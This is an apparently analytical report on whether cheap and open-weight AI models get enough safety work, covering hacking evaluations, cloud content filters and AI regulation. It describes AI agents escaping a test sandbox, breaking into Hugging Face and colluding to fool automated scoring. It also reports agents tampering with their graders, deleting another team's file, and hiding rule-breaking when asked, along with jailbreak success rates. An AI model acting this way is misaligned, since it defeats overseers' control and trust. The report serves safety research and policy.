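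The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two most capable models completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, so it was less dangerous than the best closed models only because it was less capable.

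That difference in ability may not last long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro but not K3. The lag gives defenders time to fix their systems before open models offer the same abilities without the same safeguards. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4-Pro was about eight months behind on CAISI's broader measure of ability.

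Low prices also add to the risk, however much a developer spends on safety. AISI calculated that, at July 2026 prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Shorter tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore try far more often with a cheap model, which partly makes up for its lower success rate on harder tasks.

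### Safeguards that survive release

A developer cannot recall open weights after publishing them, and users can later weaken or remove the safeguards. Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit FAR.AI had found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on many kinds of request. But xAI and Google can fix those models for every user at once, while Z.ai cannot fix copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's machines.

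Researchers are therefore looking for protection that lasts after release, such as filtering dangerous knowledge out of the text a model learns from. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and other organizations trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material useful for making biological weapons. The models knew little about the subject but did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge for more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of protection did. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a prompt.

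The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, so even a developer with thin margins could probably afford it. But it has to happen before training, so a cloud that hosts a finished model cannot add it. It will probably also work less well against hacking than against biological weapons, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming knowledge that customers want the model to have.

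Another approach, modular training, generally tries to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model, which the developer can leave out of the published version. Anthropic's Dario Amodei described recent work on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as promising, but gave no results. Anthropic had supported an earlier modular training project, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), in which researchers removed small models' knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as much training as restoring knowledge that a standard method had erased from a finished model.

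If modular training works on large models, it could also help developers make money. A company could publish the reduced version and sell the full one to customers it has checked, such as vaccine laboratories.

Clouds can also add filters to the model copies they host. In 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Free tools like this make it cheaper for clouds to add safeguards to their platforms.

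### The open letter and the attack on Hugging Face

The companies that signed the July 2026 open letter published by Microsoft argued that openness can make AI safer. They accepted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they said open models let many outsiders look for flaws and develop safeguards, and give defenders tools comparable to attackers' tools. They also warned that depending on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure".

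Amodei disagreed with the first two claims in a reply that Anthropic published. He thought it at least as likely that open weights would make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defense takes years even in the best case. He wanted to settle such questions by testing models before release, and he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good".

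Like the letter's signatories, closed-model developers have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* points out that these developers stand to gain if governments examine open models more strictly.

The institutes' work partly supports the claim about outside scrutiny. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it without using Z.ai's own service. Before Moonshot released K3's weights, the two institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. AISI also uses open weights for some of its safety research. But outside testing does not always require open weights, since the institutes could test American closed models with the filters switched off. Finding a flaw in an open model also does not fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

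An incident in the same month tested the claim about defenders. OpenAI had reduced its models' usual refusals to measure their hacking ability. The models escaped from the closed test environment, found a flaw that let them reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026), and OpenAI took about ten days to notice.

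Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack with commercial frontier models. The providers' safety controls blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, according to Silicon Canals. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella told investors on July 29 that the incident was a reason for businesses to use more than one model. Microsoft sells access to many models, so it would also benefit if businesses followed that advice.

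The letter's signatories were right about this case, since the defenders needed a model that no outside company could restrict. But Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that also does security testing, recommends another solution to the same problem, which is to give professionals access to less restricted models if they accept real accountability. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that a defense that stops one attack could go on to stop millions. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos called that overstated, because hospitals can't change their methods in a week as a criminal group can.

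The incident is also evidence that high margins alone don't make a company careful. Closed models from one of the best-funded developers carried out the attack during a test meant to measure how dangerous the models were.

### What developers publish about their testing

Developers of expensive closed models generally publish the most about safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, the model's ability to improve AI systems, and OpenAI's safeguards. Anthropic and Google publish similar documents for Claude and Gemini.

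Z.ai, by contrast, reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI, and The Next Web found no published safety framework for the model. DeepSeek published detailed safety tests of R1 in September 2025, eight months after releasing it. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 described tests of whether the model would refuse harmful prompts, but not of how much it could help someone who got past the refusals. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 gave no results for dangerous abilities, though the company later released free filter models that other companies can use.

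A company can test a model without publishing the results, so these documents are an imperfect measure of safety work. Local rules also affect what developers look for. Stanford researcher Graham Webster told reporters that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

American developers have published more about their open models. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 in 2025 described tests related to weapons and cyberattacks, and Google tested Gemma 3 for its potential to help make harmful substances. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. It tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what an attacker might achieve, and concluded that the model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for "High" risk. OpenAI earns no markup when others host gpt-oss,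 but a disaster involving the model could have damaged its much larger business selling closed models.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades developers on their safety practices. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. Four of these last five companies developed open-weight models, while xAI mainly sold closed ones. Meta was neither young nor Chinese, and it had far more money than Anthropic, so a shortage of cash cannot explain its grade. But it earned little from selling models at the time.

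### Separating price from openness

Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences. On December 1, 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Faisal reports that each model faces 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

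The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from Faisal. Gray Swan does not list prices with its results, so the comparison assumes that a company charges less for its smaller models. It also assumes, based on their names, that Gemini 4 Hydrogen is smaller than Gemini 4 Neon.

| Developer | Models | How often they cheated | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | Size |
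| Google | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8.0% and 18.6% | Size |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.0% and 62.8% | Size and generation |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | 4.1% and 14.1% | Generation |

Google's smaller models cheated much more than its larger one, but OpenAI's two models cheated at almost the same rate. Anthropic's newer Opus cheated ten percentage points less than the previous one, about the same as the difference between Google's two Gemini 4 models. The results are also imprecise, and the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

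The four open-weight models in the test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more than any of the four, so closed weights did not prevent cheating.

AISI found cheating even among the most expensive models. In July 2026 it ran five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic through hacking tasks with clear rules, and they tried to break the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of attempts (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI thought the amount of cheating depended heavily on how a developer trains its models, not only on how capable they are.

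The margin argument predicts a larger effect on misuse than on cheating, which mostly harms the customer, but Gray Swan has less evidence about misuse. Sol's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons failed in 2.3% of single attempts, and Astra's failed in 1.4%. For biological weapons, the rates were 3.3% and 2.9%. These differences fit the argument but are small.

Gray Swan also ran a public competition in November 2026, in which thousands of people tried to make 24 models misbehave. OpenAI's mid-range GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. The easiest was Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. Nvidia may have had less reason to protect the model because it profits from chips and gives the model away, as in the complement argument. Nationality and lack of money can't explain the result, since Nvidia is American and very profitable.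 But Nemotron is also less capable than the leading models, and a weak model may be easier to fool.

Gray Swan has its own commercial interests. It pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks.

Openness is more clearly associated with weak protection against misuse than low price is. Part of this association is unavoidable, because the developer of an open model cannot put filters around every copy. The rest probably reflects developers' choices before release, as the contrast between gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 suggests. Among closed models from the same company, the cheaper ones were sometimes worse and sometimes about as good, so the evidence does not show that a low price by itself leads to less safety work. The cleanest comparison would be between two equally capable models with the same kind of access but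 very different markups, and no company has yet provided one.

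## Who else could pay for or require safety work on cheap models?

If the developer of a cheap model does little to make it safe, the cloud provider that hosts it can still check the requests going in and the answers coming out. Amazon and Microsoft both sell tools for this. The tools use separate models to classify text, so they can check text for another company's model without changing that model.

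### What the clouds' filters check

Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails tool screens for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attempts to get around a model's safety training, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Customers can also ban topics or words, hide personal data, and check whether an answer agrees with the documents it draws on. But Guardrails isn't on by default. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* says that a customer has to set up a guardrail and name it in each request to the model, and pays only for the kinds of check it chooses. Some checks, such as blocking words, are free, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*.

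Microsoft's tool checks for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, jailbreaks and instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. Microsoft applies it by default to the models Azure itself sells, except audio models, and customers need Microsoft's approval to turn it off. In an older version of the service, customers could turn off a model's filter themselves and might have had to pay for it separately, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. The current default may not cover Kimi K3, which Azure customers get from Fireworks AI.

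Whether filters are on by default matters most for misuse. A bank that doesn't want its chatbot to insult people will turn a filter on, but a customer planning fraud will not. To stop that customer, the host has to use filters that customers can't turn off, or watch for suspicious use and close accounts.

Filtering is also expensive compared with the cheapest models. In December 2024, Amazon cut the price of its content filter by 80%, to 15 cents per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). At about four characters per token, the filter costs at least 60 cents per million tokens. That adds little to the $15 that Moonshot charges for a million output tokens from K3, but it is more than the 50 cents that a million input tokens for Qwen3.5 397B cost on OpenRouter in late November 2026. So customers who chose a model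 for its low price save the largest share of their bill by leaving the filter off.

### How much the filters catch

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters on more than 100,000 examples. They collected over 150 safety policies from governments, companies and professional bodies, then used AI models to write text that broke these policies and similar text that did not. The table shows the share of harmful examples that three of the filters caught in five of the areas tested.

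| Area | Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 79.7% | 1.8% | 90.0% |
| Writing code | 37.4% | 0.1% | 54.6% |
| Finance | 53.0% | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| Law | 33.1% | 0.3% | 74.3% |
| Messages on social media | 27.9% | 12.7% | 81.6% |

Microsoft's scores are so low partly because its content filter is designed to detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, while many of the examples involved fraud, forged documents or malware. The scores therefore reflect what the filter covers more than how well it works. But a customer who relied on it to stop those other kinds of misuse would have had almost no protection.

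Amazon's filter did best on cybersecurity, though judging by its scores, about a fifth of the examples it flagged there were harmless. IBM's filter made that mistake about as often and caught more of the harmful examples. IBM's filter is a small open-weight model, so a host can run it without buying a cloud provider's own tool.

The results date from June 2025, and Amazon updates its filters regularly. Some of the researchers also work for Virtue AI, which sells AI security products. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* advertises that the tool helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, but that is a best-case figure.

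### Copies elsewhere and faults in training

A filter protects only the copies of a model whose operators use it. Amazon lets customers send its filter text from models that run anywhere, including on other clouds, but someone who has downloaded a model to write malware has no reason to use the filter. Even customers who run K3 on machines rented from Amazon get no filtering unless they add it.

Filters also do little about faults in how a model learned to behave. When the agent in Gray Swan's test deleted another team's file, its command contained no hate, violence or sexual content. The agent's reasoning might have revealed the problem earlier, but Amazon's filter does not check reasoning.

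Microsoft is testing a check that comes closer by comparing an agent's actions with the user's instructions. But customers can easily leave gaps, because an agent's settings replace those of the model it uses. If a customer gives an agent its own settings and forgets to include tool use, the filter no longer checks the agent's tool use, however strict the model's settings are.

### What clouds do for their own models

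Cloud providers do more model-level safety work when the model is their own. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its MAI models and asked for public comment. Under the draft, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The last rule addresses the kind of cheating that Gray Swan measures. Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The MAI models on sale in 2026 therefore can't show whether the code works.

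*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the code covers only Microsoft's own models. A customer who picks DeepSeek from the same catalog gets a model that Microsoft never trained to follow the code. This fits Microsoft's incentives, since it keeps its main MAI models on Azure, whereas any host could use a safer version of DeepSeek.

Microsoft also tests for dangerous abilities. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), it works out how a model could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, then uses those scenarios to plan its tests. The information it gives customers varies. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to a separate technical paper for the safety results. Although Microsoft is the provider, the card's entry for acceptable use policy states only that "The provider has not supplied this information".

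Clouds publish much less about the models they list for other developers. When Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its catalog in January 2025, it said the model had been through safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but it gave no results. That April it released MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 it had trained further to give fewer harmful answers and to respond to questions that R1 avoided for political reasons. Anyone could download it, so Microsoft had paid for an improvement that other hosts could use for free. The release shows that a cloud can do safety work on another developer's model itself. But Microsoft has since stopped hosting MAI-DS-R1, and its catalog has far too many models to retrain them all.

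### Three ways to get the work done

Filters leave much of the problem unsolved, and cloud providers have little reason to improve models that their competitors also host. Governments could require tests or make companies pay for harm, or companies and governments could share the cost of safety work.

| Approach | Who pays | Does it reach foreign open-weight developers? | Clouds' gain from cheap models |
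|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | The developer, unless a host or government runs the tests | Mainly through the companies that host or sell their models | Falls if free models arrive late or stay off the market |
| Liability for developers | The developer and its insurer | Hardly, because courts struggle to collect money abroad | Falls if developers stop releasing free models |
| Liability for hosts | The cloud, and customers through higher prices | Indirectly, because hosts can refuse unsafe models | Falls the most |
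| Shared funding | Companies or taxpayers | It can pay to test their models but can't force them to change anything | Hardly changes |

**Mandatory testing.** Dario Amodei, in the statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, proposed that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, go through tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risks are risks that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.)

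A developer that earns nothing from a free model may prefer not to release it if it has to pay for the tests, but a cloud could pay instead. In Cournot's example, a cloud with a third of the market gains $296 from a free model if computing still costs $60 per job, or $163 if competition lowers that price to $40. Both gains exceed the price of a $100 test, so the cloud would pay for the test by itself if the law barred it from hosting an untested model. Once one cloud had paid, the others could use the same result, so each would prefer to wait for another to pay. A rule that made every host contribute would prevent this.

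A testing rule that only hosts have to follow would cover Chinese models on American clouds, but it would not reach the people most likely to misuse those models. Amodei makes the same point about banning businesses from using open models, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they endanger it too.

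The US government already has blunter ways to put pressure on foreign developers. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). If it had, American companies would have needed a license to use those companies' models. Cloud providers would have lost some of their cheapest models without any of those models becoming safer.

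Liability would give companies a reason to prevent harm to outsiders by making them pay for it. In the earlier invented example, safety work costing 15 a year prevented 600 of expected harm to outsiders, so a company that had to pay for one fortieth of that harm would break even on the work. But a developer with a thin margin already stands to lose everything it has if a serious incident occurs, and a court cannot take more than that. Liability would therefore change the developer's decision only if the law also required it to buy insurance.

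Large cloud providers have the money to pay damages, and courts can make them pay. If the law held providers responsible for the open models they host, they would have to test those models, ask developers to promise to cover damages, charge more or stop offering some of them. The proposed US executive order on hosting Chinese models would have worked this way. Providers would also have a reason to steer customers towards renting machines and loading the models themselves, unless the law counted that as hosting too. People harmed by a model also often can't prove which copy of it caused the harm.

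**Shared funding.** A levy of 0.01% on what businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised about $17 million for safety work. Every cloud provider would pay in proportion to its sales, so none could leave the cost to the others. Providers have least reason to oppose this approach, because at that rate they would keep almost all their profit from cheap models.

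Governments already pay for some of this work through CAISI and AISI. Companies do less to share the cost. Microsoft has set up an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), but the alliance doesn't divide the cost of testing among the rival clouds that sell the same models. Shared money could also pay for open filters like IBM's, or for methods such as removing dangerous knowledge from training data. Foreign developers could use those methods for free, but nobody could make them.

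### The law in December 2026

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has applied to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. They must document how they built a model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A code of practice written with the European Commission explains how to comply. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that commented on the drafts, notes that the code requires disclosure to regulators and to companies that use the model, but only encourages developers to consider what they could tell the public.

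Developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. They lose these exemptions if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

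This threshold can miss cheap models. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of six calculations per parameter per token puts V3's training at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. Yet a later version of R1 complied with nearly all the malicious requests in CAISI's jailbreak test. A model below the threshold joins the category only if the Commission decides to add it.

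The exemptions also depend on the license. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model does not count as open-source if large users need a separate commercial license, so Moonshot's K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max would probably not qualify. A developer that uses its license to earn a share of the clouds' revenue therefore takes on more duties, but it also has more money to meet them.

New EU rules on defective products, which cover software, are due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026. They exempt free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is responsible for the defects. This puts the cost on a business that earns money from the free component, but it is less clear whether a cloud provider that only hosts a model counts as such a business.

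The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. That liability might apply when an agent breaks into a computer network on its own, but probably not when a person uses a model to do it.

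States have acted on their own. Massachusetts considered a bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and civil penalties. Anthropic supported that bill, while OpenAI later endorsed a version without these requirements, according to Axios. Repeated tests are more useful for closed models, because a failed test of an open-weight model can only serve as a warning to people who have already downloaded it.

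### Would such rules protect closed developers?

David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that his own company can follow easily and its competitors cannot. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports Sacks's argument that a regulator would work like a DMV, the state office that licenses drivers, and make models wait in long queues for approval. Sacks argues that American companies would then fall behind China, which he thinks would not adopt the same limits. He also thinks AI is "too powerful to centralize" in a few companies.

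Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favor smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. Kahn mostly agrees with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates them closely, but he accepts that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. He adds that China already has stricter rules than the US on labeling AI-generated content.

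The exemptions Amodei lists would affect cheap models differently. A limit based on spending could exempt a very capable model if its developer was efficient, just as the EU's threshold can, while a limit based on capability would cover it. The capability limit is better for safety, but it only partly answers Sacks's argument, because the open models that would need testing are the ones almost as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and these put the most pressure on those companies' prices. There are few open models that close to the frontier, so losing even a few could noticeably affect prices.

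How much the rules favor closed developers depends largely on who pays for testing. If testing cost $15 million a year, Anthropic could cover it with less than 0.1% of its revenue from the third quarter of 2026. For Moonshot, it would have been about 5% of annualized revenue as of June. A developer that earned nothing from its model would have to find all the money elsewhere. Funding the tests with public money or a levy on cloud providers would remove most of this disadvantage.

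If regulators held every model for testing for the same length of time, open models would still be about four months behind closed ones, as Mozilla estimates they are now. But testers might need longer for an open model, because they would also have to find out what happens when someone removes its safeguards. Two extra months would lengthen the gap by half and give closed developers more time to charge high prices.
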